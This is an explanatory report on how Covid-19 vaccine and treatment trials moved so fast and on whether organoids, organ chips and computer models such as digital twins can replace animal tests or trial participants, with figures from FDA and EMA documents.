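Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had a stabilized design for the protein within a day of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Within five days, production for human trials had begun, while animal tests were still going on. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes these early steps. Most of the later figures come from the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020).

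| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives a dose (Phase 1) | 66 |
| May 29 | Phase 2 starts, with 600 participants | 140 |
| July 27 | Phase 3 starts, with 30,351 participants | 199 |
| November 7 | Cutoff for the first analysis, with 95 cases | 302 |
| November 30 | Moderna applies for emergency authorization | 325 |
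| December 18 | FDA authorizes the vaccine | 343 |

The FDA wanted a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases, and enough data to be confident that the true figure was above 30%. Moderna planned to analyze the trial after 151 cases, with earlier checks at 53 and 106. Cases came in so fast that the first check included 95, with 90 in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. Two weeks later the totals were 185 and 11, so the vaccine had prevented 94.1% of cases.

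The biggest change from normal practice was that steps overlapped. Phase 2 began while researchers were still following the Phase 1 volunteers, and Phase 3 began 59 days later. Moderna sent data to the FDA while the trials were running, and the agency took 18 days to decide on the application, compared with about a year for an ordinary new drug. *Initial analysis of viral dynamics and circulating viral variants* reports that a central ethics committee approved the protocol for the Phase 3 trial, which had 99 sites.

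The FDA still required follow-up, but it accepted less of it before deciding on emergency authorization. Half the participants had to be at least two months past their second dose, because harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks. The trial was due to follow people for about 25 months. Full approval did not come until January 31, 2022, according to *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development*. Emergency authorization also has a lower standard of proof, requiring only that a product "may be effective". It is available only in declared emergencies when there is no adequate approved alternative, so the maker of a promising cancer drug normally cannot use it.

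### Where the time savings came from

The vaccine's developers had a long head start. They had already studied MERS, a related coronavirus, and found two small changes that hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna had also worked on its manufacturing process for ten years, according to its *mRNA-1273 Sponsor Briefing Document* (2020). Corbett and colleagues write that a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year to prepare for its first trial, while an RNA vaccine takes weeks. Using RNA alone probably saved about as much time as the whole program took.

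Public money made the overlap between trials possible. Companies usually wait for one trial's results before they risk money on the next. *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* describes how the US government paid for Moderna's Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. This let the company plan the next trial before it had the last one's results.

Companies also made doses that they would have had to throw away if the vaccines had failed. By May 1, Moderna was working with the manufacturer Lonza toward a billion doses, according to *Vaccination is the most effective and best way to avoid the disease*. Making doses early did not speed up authorization, but it meant vaccination could start as soon as the FDA decided (Medical Xpress, 2020). Even so, widespread distribution took about another year and a half after the first vaccines were developed, as Amodei pointed out in an interview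 (Fortune, 2026).

Regulatory priority shortened the final review by up to 11 months compared with an ordinary application. The real saving was smaller, because the FDA made only a provisional decision at that point and did much of the work on full approval later.

High infection rates did the most to shorten Phase 3. The trial took more than three months to record its first 95 cases but only two weeks to record the next 101, because a winter wave had begun. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have had about 20 cases by November 21, too few for even its first check, and no reform of ethics review or drug regulation could have made up for the shortfall.

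### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients with Covid-19, started even faster. It began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. The typical site in the American heart trials had needed 255 days.

The organizers obtained the usual permissions. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that an ethics committee and the British medicines regulator approved the trial, and that patients or their legal representatives gave written consent. But the consent form was short, almost any patient with suspected or confirmed Covid-19 could join, and doctors entered only basic information online. Staff filled in one more form when the patient died, went home or reached day 28. *Large simple randomized controlled trials*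 traces this approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s that kept enrollment simple so that busy hospitals could take part.

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020. By June 8, it had randomly assigned 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, or about 140 a day, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid doctors had used for decades. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 patients were assigned to the drug and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The difference was much larger among patients on ventilators, at 29.3% compared with 41.4%, while patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit.

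On June 16, the researchers announced the result, 89 days after the first patient joined. Many small trials at separate hospitals could have missed a difference of under three percentage points. RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were already giving to many Covid-19 patients, did not help.

Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, so nobody had to prepare placebos. Knowing the treatment can bias a trial of pain or depression, but it matters much less when the outcome is death. A new drug could not have moved as fast, because it would have lacked the safety records and factories that RECOVERY's first treatments already had. AI might therefore help patients soonest by finding existing drugs worth adding to such a trial.

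### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect consenting volunteers under medical supervision. If half the volunteers first get a vaccine and half a placebo, a trial with about 100 people can show whether the vaccine works, because researchers don't have to wait for chance infections. Researchers have used the method for influenza, malaria and other diseases, and the FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely on the results of a challenge trial.

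*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* argued for such trials early in the pandemic. It proposed recruiting healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 from places where the virus was spreading, who faced a low risk of severe illness and might well have caught the virus anyway. Supporters added that society lets people take larger risks for others, such as donating a kidney, and that each month without a vaccine led to many thousands of deaths.

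The main ethical objection was that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so researchers could not fully inform volunteers about the risk. Volunteers could also infect people who had not consented. *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* (Levine, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020) discussed these problems and the scientific problem that a vaccine that protects healthy young adults may not protect the elderly, who needed it most.

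The British government commissioned a challenge study in 2020, but the first volunteers started only on March 6, 2021, eleven weeks after the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine. Researchers put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 30 and kept them in quarantine for at least two weeks. Of the 34 in the main analysis, 18 became infected. Their symptoms were mild to moderate, and none had a serious adverse event. But *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* found that infected volunteers scored somewhat lower than the others on tests of memory and thinking over the following year, although none reported lasting problems. The group was small, but critics had worried about unexpected effects of this kind.

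In a second British study, researchers tried to infect 36 people who already had antibodies. The highest dose was 10,000 times the lowest, but no one developed a sustained infection, according to *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*. By then, most potential volunteers had some immunity, which made the method much harder to use for testing vaccines.

Preparing for challenge trials earlier would have helped somewhat. Before they could test a vaccine this way, researchers had to grow the virus to medical standards, prepare secure rooms and find a dose that infected most people without making them very ill. If they had finished by July 27, when Moderna's Phase 3 trial began, they would have had a result in late September, about six weeks before the cutoff for Moderna's first analysis. This assumes four weeks between doses, two weeks for immunity to develop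 and two weeks of quarantine. The FDA would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, which a challenge trial with 100 volunteers can't provide. Challenge trials would save more time for a disease that is too rare for an ordinary vaccine trial to finish quickly.

### Could the vaccines have been approved in two months?

Amodei writes that the mRNA vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months" instead of nine. The nine months match the time from the first volunteer's dose to authorization. Two months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, nobody had received a dose. Two months after the first dose, in mid-May, the vaccine had been through little more than the first part of Phase 1. *Mini-Review Discussing the Reliability and Efficiency of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that this part had 45 participants and that three people on the highest dose had severe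 side effects. Even two months after Phase 3 began, about half the participants had only just received their second injection.

Approval in May would therefore have relied on animal tests and antibody levels. Researchers did not yet know what antibody level protected people, and later used Phase 3 data to find out. Another mRNA vaccine, made by CureVac, was only 48.2% effective, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*. New variants were circulating during CureVac's trial, so the vaccine might have done better in 2020. Still, a regulator who approved mRNA vaccines on early data could easily have approved one that missed the FDA's 50% minimum.

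There is a serious argument for taking that chance. During the pandemic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *My vaccine crackpottery* that 10,000 people were dying of Covid-19 for every day of delay. A vaccine that prevents half of cases is much better than none. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* also reports that Moderna's result held up, with 93.2% efficacy after a median of 5.3 months. Even the large trial did not reveal the vaccine's best-known serious side effect, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affects young men. Doctors recognized it in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine.

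But few people would have benefited from approval in May, because Moderna was only starting to arrange mass production. Aaronson also considers the objection that a rushed vaccine would have lost public trust. Between 16% and 40% of Americans already told pollsters they would refuse one.

Developers could have saved some time without lowering the standard of evidence. If Phase 3 had started two weeks after the first volunteers' second dose, all participants had joined on the same day, and the FDA had decided immediately, approval could have come a little over four months after the first human dose, provided that infections were common enough. The first volunteers would have needed six weeks, and Phase 3 would have needed four weeks between injections plus two months of follow-up. Approval in two months would have required the FDA to accept weaker evidence.

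Researchers might develop a future vaccine sooner if they collected more of the evidence beforehand. In an interview with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), the virologist Florian Krammer said that research institutions working together could produce vaccines in as little as three months. He attributed much of the delay in 2020 to having to start almost from scratch. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families known to infect people, and researchers could prepare vaccine designs for these as they did for MERS.

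### Which diseases resemble Covid-19

Fast trials need outcomes that are common and appear soon. The table compares four of the trials discussed so far by how often the outcome occurred among people who did not get the new treatment.

| Trial | Outcome | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY (dexamethasone) | Death | 26% within 28 days |
| Moderna's vaccine | Covid-19 with symptoms | 1.3% in about two months after the second dose |
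| Lenacapavir | HIV infection | About 2% a year |
| Denosumab | Hip fracture | 1.2% in three years |

Influenza and other infections that spread quickly are most like Covid-19, but only while an outbreak lasts. Researchers began trials of a vaccine against SARS, another coronavirus, after the 2003 outbreak. The epidemic faded and the money ran out, according to Your Local Epidemiologist. Heart attacks and severe infections in hospital are also good candidates for trials like RECOVERY, because many patients arrive every day and doctors know within weeks who has survived.

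Unlike Covid-19, Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, and researchers disagree about its causes, so they have no equivalent of the spike protein to aim at. Public money and fast review can't supply a target. By 2020, scientists had tried for more than three decades to make an HIV vaccine, with generous funding and many willing volunteers, but had not succeeded. Amodei also treats aging as a harder case because it happens over decades, and he hopes that better laboratory models and simulations will reduce the need for repeated trials.

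### Whether the faster procedures lasted

RECOVERY was still testing treatments in December 2024, and its comparison of higher steroid doses included hospitals in Nepal, Indonesia, Vietnam, South Africa and Ghana, according to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*.

Ordinary trials have not matched the speed of Covid-19 trials. In 2025, setting up a trial in Britain still took about 250 days, and drug development worldwide was no faster than in 2022. One reason is that regulators and hospitals gave Covid-19 research priority, which they can't do for every drug. British hospitals stopped opening most other new studies in the spring of 2020 to make room for it, and the gaps between trials in ordinary drug programs grew longer.

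Simple consent forms, short data forms and a single ethics review don't have this limit, because they reduce the work in each trial. The FDA's real-time trial pilot is also meant to make continuous data review available outside an emergency. ISIS-2 used the same approach as RECOVERY more than thirty years earlier, so sponsors could have adopted much of that design at any time since.

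## Organoids and organ chips in place of animal tests

Sponsors usually test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, but these tests can take months and still give misleading results. Human tissue grown in the laboratory could replace some of them. In one study, a liver chip identified most of a group of drugs that had harmed people after passing animal tests. But even dropping animal safety tests entirely would bring the first human dose forward by only about five months for a typical small-molecule drug and less for a typical antibody, and the drug would still have to go through human trials.

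### How the models work

An organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. They take the stem cells from a biopsy, or turn a person's skin or blood cells back into stem cells, and place them in a soft gel. They then add the chemical signals that would guide the cells in the body. As the cells divide, they arrange themselves into structures like those of the organ. A gut organoid takes a week or two to form, while a brain organoid takes months. Researchers can add a drug to an organoid and see whether its cells die or stop doing their usual work. Liver organoids, for example, produce the blood protein albumin and some of the enzymes that break down drugs, according to *Organ-on-a-chip meets artificial intelligence in drug evaluation*.

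An organ chip grows cells in flowing liquid. In the liver chip made by the American company Emulate, a porous membrane separates two narrow channels in clear, flexible plastic. Liver cells grow in the upper channel, and the lower one contains immune cells, cells that form scars and cells from the lining of blood vessels. The liquid carries nutrients and the drug being tested past the cells. Researchers collect the liquid that flows out and measure albumin, which falls when liver cells stop working, and ALT, an enzyme that doctors also use as a sign of liver damage. Liver cells grown alone lose function over time, but the flow and the neighboring cells help preserve it.

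The liver can turn a harmless drug into a substance that damages the kidney, brain or bone marrow, and a liver chip alone cannot detect that damage. Researchers can connect several chips to look for such effects, but these still lack most of the body's hormones and immune responses. Tissue grown from stem cells also tends to resemble a fetus's organs more than those of a 70-year-old. Researchers cannot use chips to find out whether a drug makes people dizzy or depressed, effects they can detect at least crudely in animals.

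### The liver chip study

In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022), Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues tested 27 drugs on 870 of Emulate's chips. Of the drugs, 22 can damage the liver and 5 were harmless comparisons. The researchers exposed chips to each drug for about a week, at a range of concentrations based on its peak level in patients' blood. The people who dosed and analyzed the chips did not know which drug was which.

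Sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it clears. The study's headline figures are 87% sensitivity and 100% specificity, but they come from only the 18 drugs that the researchers tested on cells from two donors.

| Analysis | Harmful drugs flagged | Harmless drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One donor, 27 drugs | 17 of 22 (77%) | 5 of 5 |
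| Two donors, 18 drugs | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |
| Two donors, 18 drugs, older method and cutoff | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |

The chip flagged 13 of 15 harmful drugs (87%), so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 96%. Its specificity is even less certain. A chip that wrongly flagged 63% of harmless drugs would still have a 5% chance of clearing three in a row, and a company might abandon a good drug after a false alarm. Ewart and colleagues also used the same data to choose the cutoff that produced the 87% figure, aiming to catch as many harmful drugs as possible without a false alarm. A new set of drugs would be a fairer test. Many of the researchers worked for Emulate.

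All the harmful drugs had looked safe enough in animals to enter human trials. One was fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that killed 5 of the 15 patients in a 1993 trial, and the chip flagged it. The study is good evidence that the chip can catch dangers that animal tests miss. But it included no drugs that companies had dropped because of animal results, so it doesn't show whether the chip would catch those too. A company would need to know that before it stopped using animals. Ewart and colleagues themselves propose using the chip before animal studies, to weed out bad candidates early.

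The comparison with spheroids, simpler balls of liver cells, has a similar problem. Spheroids caught only 47% of the harmful drugs, but the researchers had added eight drugs that spheroids had predicted poorly in earlier work.

Animal tests are also imperfect. Olson and colleagues (2000) examined 150 compounds that had harmed people and found that animal studies had predicted 71% of the harms. FDA (2026) is more critical, noting that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval. That figure is weak evidence about whether animal tests protect volunteers, because many of these drugs fail for lack of benefit. The Pfizer trials that Emanuel and colleagues examined had no drug-related deaths, probably in part because of animal testing.

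Tests on human cells can also mislead. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) uses the TGN1412 disaster, which monkey tests had failed to predict, to argue for tests on human blood and immune cells. But a paper it cites, by Vessillier and colleagues (2015), found that tests on whole blood predicted the reaction poorly, so researchers have to validate each version of a test separately.

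### Tumor organoids and patients' responses

Cancer researchers can compare organoids directly with patients by growing organoids from a patient's tumor and treating both the organoids and the patient with the same drug. Vlachogiannis and colleagues (2018) did this for advanced cancers of the digestive system. In 21 comparisons, the organoid results matched all 7 cases in which the patient responded to the drug and 13 of the 14 in which the patient did not. Yao and colleagues (2020) studied 80 patients with rectal cancer and found that organoids predicted the response to chemotherapy and radiation with about 84% accuracy.

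How well tumor organoids predict a patient's response depends on the drug. Ooft and colleagues (2019) found that colorectal tumor organoids predicted the response to irinotecan-based treatments in more than 80% of patients, but did not predict the response to 5-fluorouracil with oxaliplatin, another common combination.

In a later trial, the same group used organoids to choose treatments. They grew organoids from 31 of 54 patients, and 6 patients received a drug that had worked on their organoids. None of the six patients' tumors shrank enough to count as a response. The trial was small, and the organoids may have received drug concentrations higher than patients can tolerate. Still, using organoids to choose treatments is a more demanding test than checking their predictions against treatments that patients were getting anyway.

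If organoids reliably predicted patients' responses, sponsors could enroll mostly patients likely to benefit and run smaller trials. But growing the organoids would take several weeks, and some patients with advanced cancer cannot wait that long.

### What US regulators accept

Congress removed the reference to animal tests from the drug law in December 2022, through the FDA Modernization Act 2.0. Sponsors can now support a first human trial with "nonclinical tests", which may or may not involve animals. The FDA's regulations kept the old wording for almost four more years. On September 21, FDA (2026) announced a rule to change it, but the rule does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal research, notes in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) that the FDA does not expect the new wording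 to change what companies do.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA Modernization Act 2.0 | Lets sponsors use non-animal tests | Law since December 2022 |
| FDA roadmap, April 2025 | Plans to make animal studies the exception, starting with antibodies | Under way |
| Antibody guidance, December 2025 | Shortens or drops long monkey studies | Draft |
| Guidance on new methods, March 2026 | Explains how to validate a method | Draft |
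| Cancer drug guidance, May 2026 | Covers streamlined safety studies for biological and conjugated drugs | Draft |
| FDA rule, September 2026 | Replaces "animal" with "nonclinical" in regulations | Open for comment until December 7, in force from February 4, 2027 at the earliest |
| FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Would order the FDA to make that change within a year | Not yet law in late September 2026, after the Senate and House passed different versions |

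The antibody draft is the most specific. According to Holland & Knight (2025), it treats safety studies of more than three months in monkeys or other non-rodents as generally unwarranted. Sponsors would combine three-month results with what they know about similar antibodies, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance to reduce primate testing for certain antibodies* adds that some could skip even the three-month study. The draft covers only antibodies with a single target. *FDA guidance would cut back on using monkeys for safety testing* (Hayes, 2025) notes that it excludes those that carry a toxic drug. Much of the planned reduction therefore comes from better use of existing knowledge, which does not require organ chips.

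FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), the March draft, allows a sponsor to submit results from a method that nobody has validated. Reviewers will weigh those results together with everything else they know about the drug, and may not rely on them. Validation means establishing that a method is accurate, reliable and relevant for a stated purpose, such as choosing a first dose. Qualification, a further step, is a formal decision by the FDA that developers can rely on a tool for a particular purpose.

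By April 2026, a liver system in the category that includes organ chips had reached the final stages of qualification, and the program had more than 16 active submissions. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, which helps assess liver disease in human trials and does not replace an animal test. When the FDA announced the roadmap in 2025, it also said it aimed to start a pilot within a year for antibodies tested mostly without animals, but its summary of first-year accomplishments does not list one.

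The FDA already accepts some simpler replacements, such as reconstructed human skin for testing whether a substance causes allergic reactions. Researchers understand the chain of events behind these reactions and have checked the tests against known chemicals. Liver damage has many causes, so a single test is harder to validate. Axios' *Phaseout of animal testing offers moment of truth for "organs-on-chips"* (2025) reports that even supporters of organ chips say alternatives for every use may take years.

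Rise for Animals objects that the FDA expects new methods to be validated but never demanded this of animal tests. The objection is fair, though reviewers have decades of experience comparing animal results with what later happened to people. Sponsors could gain similar experience with chips by running both kinds of test for a while, but they would not save animals or time during that period.

### Time saved before the first dose

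Published estimates do not isolate the time that animal tests add. HHS hopes to save 6 to 12 months with leaner applications, but part of that saving would come from leaving out unnecessary manufacturing data. A rough calculation is still possible.

Suppose the animal safety tests for a small molecule take six months: one to find suitable doses, one to dose the animals regularly, one to see whether they recover, and three to examine tissues and write the report. If chip tests took one to two months instead, the company would save four to five months. Dropping only one of the two usual species would save little time, because laboratories can test both at once.

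For an antibody, the company also has to develop cells that produce it and make a batch pure enough for people, which can easily take a year. Dropping the animal tests saves time only if that batch is ready before the animal report would be. If it is ready two months before, the company saves two months.

| Change | Small molecule | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| One species instead of two | 0 to 1 month | Usually none, since many antibodies work only in monkeys and people |
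| No animal safety tests before the first dose | 4 to 5 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Later monkey study cut from six months to three | Outside the draft guidance | 0 to 3 months, after the first dose |

The six-month monkey study usually runs while people are already taking the drug in early trials. Shortening it speeds up development only if waiting for its results would delay a longer human trial.

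A five-month saving is about 3% of a 15.5-year program. The financial saving is also modest for a large company. The FDA's report, citing a cost calculator on Emulate's website, estimates that a typical antibody program uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million. That is around 1% of the $650 million to $750 million the agency estimates for developing an antibody. For a small company that has yet to test anything in people, $7 million and a few months may determine whether a drug gets tested at all.

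### Human trials that better models could avoid

Organoids and organ chips mostly replace animal tests, so a drug that passes tests on a chip still has to go through Phase 1, 2 and 3 clinical trials. Organoids and chips would shorten the clinical stage only if they predicted results in patients well enough to make some trials unnecessary.

The FDA has relied on cell tests before. In 2017, it expanded its approval of the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor from 10 mutations to 33, partly because the drug had worked in laboratory cells carrying the added mutations. Some of these are so rare that a separate trial for each would have been impractical. The FDA could rely on the cells because earlier trials had shown how the drug affected patients, and because the disease comes from a single faulty protein that researchers can test directly. Few common diseases meet both conditions.

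Better safety tests could also keep unsafe drugs out of trials. Ewart and colleagues attribute 13% of safety failures in trials to liver damage. If their liver chip caught 87% of these, it would prevent about 11% of safety failures. Harrison (2016) found that safety caused about a quarter of failures in Phases 2 and 3, so the chip would prevent roughly 3 in 100 failures there. Chips that worked equally well for the heart, nerves, immune system and gut would raise that to about 17 in 100, though nobody has shown that they can. Other drugs could then use the freed places in trials.

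### Donor consent and brain organoids

Organoids can partly replace samples from healthy brains, but the cells still come from people. The US consent exemption for leftover tissue from unidentified donors is harder to defend for organoids, because organoids carry the donor's genome and some can keep growing for years. A patient who doesn't mind a laboratory studying a removed tumor may object to a company selling living tissue grown from it, or to anyone turning skin cells into brain tissue.

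Some ethicists favor broad consent, in which donors agree to a range of future uses and a committee oversees those uses. Donors can withdraw, but a tissue bank may be unable to recover organoids it has already sent to other laboratories. Strict consent rules could make it harder to collect cells from many people, which safety tests need. In the liver chip study's first analysis, two drugs appeared toxic in cells from only one of two donors.

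Brain organoids also raise the question of whether the tissue itself could be harmed. Current organoids are tiny, lack a body and normally receive no sensory signals. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, found no evidence that brain organoids could feel pain or be conscious, and did not ask for special review.

That could change as the models improve. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted human brain organoids into newborn rats, where the human cells matured further than in a dish and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. Some ethicists want limits in place before anyone grows tissue that might suffer. Others worry that early limits would block useful research to prevent a harm that may never occur. A limit on the size or maturity of brain organoids would probably affect Alzheimer's research more than most,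 because scientists need tissue that resembles an old brain.

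## Computer models in place of trial participants

Researchers can test a treatment on virtual patients in a computer simulation called an in silico trial. Regulators already accept computer models for choosing doses, planning trials and modestly reducing the number of participants. These uses usually save months at most, because people still have to take the drug and researchers still have to wait for the outcome. A model that replaced a large trial could save years, but researchers would first have to show that its predictions match what happens in real patients.

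### Predicting doses and drug interactions

A physiologically based model treats the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow. For a typical organ, the computer solves this equation:

V × dC/dt = Q × (C_blood − C/K)

C is the drug's concentration in the organ, and dC/dt is how fast it changes. V is the organ's volume, Q is the blood flow through it, and C_blood is the concentration in the arriving blood. K is the concentration in the tissue divided by the concentration in the blood leaving it. The drug builds up as long as more arrives than leaves. In the liver's equation, modelers also subtract the rate at which enzymes break down the drug.

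The FDA relied on such a model when it approved the blood cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013. A strong blocker of the enzyme that breaks down ibrutinib had raised exposure to the drug 24-fold in healthy volunteers. Modelers then simulated two weaker blockers and predicted a rise of about six- to ninefold. The predictions went into the drug's label, with advice to lower the dose, although the company had not tested those combinations in a trial.

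An interaction study usually needs only a few dozen volunteers and can run alongside larger trials. Skipping one spares the volunteers some risk but rarely leads to earlier approval.

### Planning a trial

Statisticians can simulate a planned trial thousands of times, varying its size and length. In 2013, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted a tool that does this for mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Its model, built on data from earlier patients, describes how test scores decline, how patients respond to a placebo and how many drop out. A sponsor could use it to check whether a 12-month trial would probably miss an effect that an 18-month trial would detect.

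The tool cannot show whether a drug works, because the user has to enter an assumed effect. It can prevent a trial too small to give an answer, but sometimes the simulation shows that the trial should be longer.

### Digital twins and smaller control groups

In a trial, a digital twin is a model's prediction of how a particular participant would fare without the treatment. Researchers use it in four steps:

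1. They train a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care.
2. They enter each new participant's age, test results and other measurements from before treatment, and the model predicts that person's untreated outcome.
3. They assign participants to the drug or the placebo at random, as usual.
4. When the trial ends, they estimate the drug's effect with an equation that includes the prediction.

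The equation is an ordinary linear regression:

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × prediction + error

Treatment is 1 for participants who got the drug and 0 for the others, so b is the drug's effect. Suppose the model predicts that one participant will lose 8 points on a memory test and another will lose 2. Without the predictions, that 6-point gap looks like random variation, which makes a drug's effect harder to detect. The regression removes the part of the variation that the predictions explain.

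If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes, they explain a share r² of the variation, so a trial that would otherwise need n participants needs about n × (1 − r²). At r = 0.5, the trial can be at most 25% smaller. The table starts from a trial with 500 people in each group. Sponsors can shrink both groups, or keep all 500 people on the drug and shrink only the control group.

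| Correlation r | Total if both groups shrink | Total if only the control group shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 (500 controls) |
| 0.3 | 910 | 917 (417 controls) |
| 0.5 | 750 | 800 (300 controls) |
| 0.7 | 510 | 671 (171 controls) |

Shrinking only the control group removes fewer participants from the trial, but it preserves the evidence on side effects and gives each participant a better chance of getting the drug.

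The EMA accepted a version of this method in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). Unlearn, which developed the method, presents it as the framework for trials with digital twins in its *Summary of the EMA September 2022 Qualification Opinion for PROCOVA™* (2022). Regulators can accept the method mainly because an inaccurate model does little harm. Because patients are assigned to the drug at random, wrong predictions affect both groups alike. The trial loses the expected gain in precision, but a useless drug is no more likely to look effective, provided that the researchers finalize the model before they see the trial's results.

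A model that predicts less accurately than expected can still leave a trial too small. If a sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrolls 750 people, but the real correlation is 0.3, the chance of detecting the drug's effect falls from 80% to about 72%. The EMA therefore wants sponsors to measure the correlation on data they did not use to train the model, and to allow for a lower correlation in the trial.

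The opinion also covers only outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as test scores, so it does not apply to trials that count deaths or fractures. The agency did not endorse any general way of building the model, and it warned that old data may be misleading if treatment has changed. Alzheimer's disease was a favorable first case because there were more than 150 past randomized trials to learn from and standard care had hardly changed in 17 years.

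Many trials already adjust for a simple measurement, such as each patient's score at the start. If that score has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and adding a digital twin raises the correlation to 0.5, the trial needs only about 11% fewer participants than it would with the score alone.

Later results suggest savings of about that size. Wang and colleagues (2025), from the drug company AbbVie and Unlearn, applied digital twins to a finished Alzheimer's trial. The twins' predictions had correlations of 0.30 to 0.39 with participants' actual outcomes, enough to cut the total number of participants by 9% to 15%, or the control group alone by 17% to 26%. The cut in total participants would save about one and a half to two and a half months of a typical 16.3-month enrollment period, but each patient would still have to be followed for just as long.

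Statisticians have not settled how far to take the method. One discussion question for a 2025 workshop of EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, was what regulators would accept as the main analysis of a pivotal trial.

### Replacing the control group

Researchers need far fewer participants if they give everyone the drug and compare the results with those of past patients. In 2017, the FDA approved cerliponase alfa, a treatment for a fatal inherited brain disease in children, after a study compared 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. The untreated disease follows a fairly predictable course, and children given a placebo would have needed repeated infusions into the brain.

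A model could replace those records. If researchers knew exactly how patients would fare on average without the drug, a trial of 250 treated patients would estimate the drug's effect as precisely as a randomized trial of 1,000.

But any error in the predicted course becomes an error in the drug's estimated benefit. Suppose a model trained on old records predicts that untreated patients will lose 10 points, but better care has since reduced the actual loss to 8. Patients on a useless drug would also lose 8 points, so the drug would appear to prevent a fifth of the decline. Enrolling more patients would make this wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. In a randomized trial, the controls would lose 8 points too, so the drug would show no benefit.

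### Replacing a trial

The best-known simulator that the FDA accepts in place of a whole stage of testing is the UVA/Padova model of type 1 diabetes, built by researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In January 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator has 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children, who differ in how their blood sugar responds to meals and insulin. The researchers modeled meals using studies that had traced sugar through the bodies of 204 people without diabetes. Developers can now see within minutes whether a new program would let a virtual child's blood sugar fall dangerously low.

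The pumps still had to be tested in people. Control-IQ, a system that grew out of the Virginia research, went through a six-month randomized trial with 168 patients before the FDA authorized it in 2019. Diabetes is also unusually well suited to simulation, because blood sugar depends strongly on a few known influences and a sensor can measure it every few minutes. Even so, the researchers revised the model in 2013, partly to simulate low blood sugar better.

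Simulations can replace more testing of medical devices when the risk follows from known physics. For example, a pacemaker's metal wire can heat up in an MRI scanner. Engineers calculate the heating for many wire positions and body shapes, including dangerous ones that no ethics committee would let them test on volunteers. They check the calculations against measurements in a gel that imitates tissue.

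FDA scientists have also simulated an entire imaging trial. Badano and colleagues (2018) compared two kinds of breast X-ray in 2,986 virtual patients, with software reading the images, and reached the same conclusion as an earlier trial with real patients and radiologists. They could do this because they could calculate how X-rays pass through tissue, but simulating a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug would require knowing how the disease responds to the drug.

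### Models of cells and virtual patients

AI researchers hope to learn from data how a cell changes when they add a drug or alter a gene. A model that predicts these changes is called a virtual cell. Much of the training data comes from experiments in which researchers switch off individual genes and then measure the activity of thousands of others in each cell.

Researchers check whether a model has learned anything useful by comparing it with very simple predictions, called baselines. The baselines in *MRFlow* (2026) include the average untreated cell, the average of the training data and a basic regression. Simple baselines often match the virtual cell models, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) tested seven deep-learning models on leukemia cells in which researchers had activated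 two genes at once, and none did better than adding up the separate effects of the two genes.

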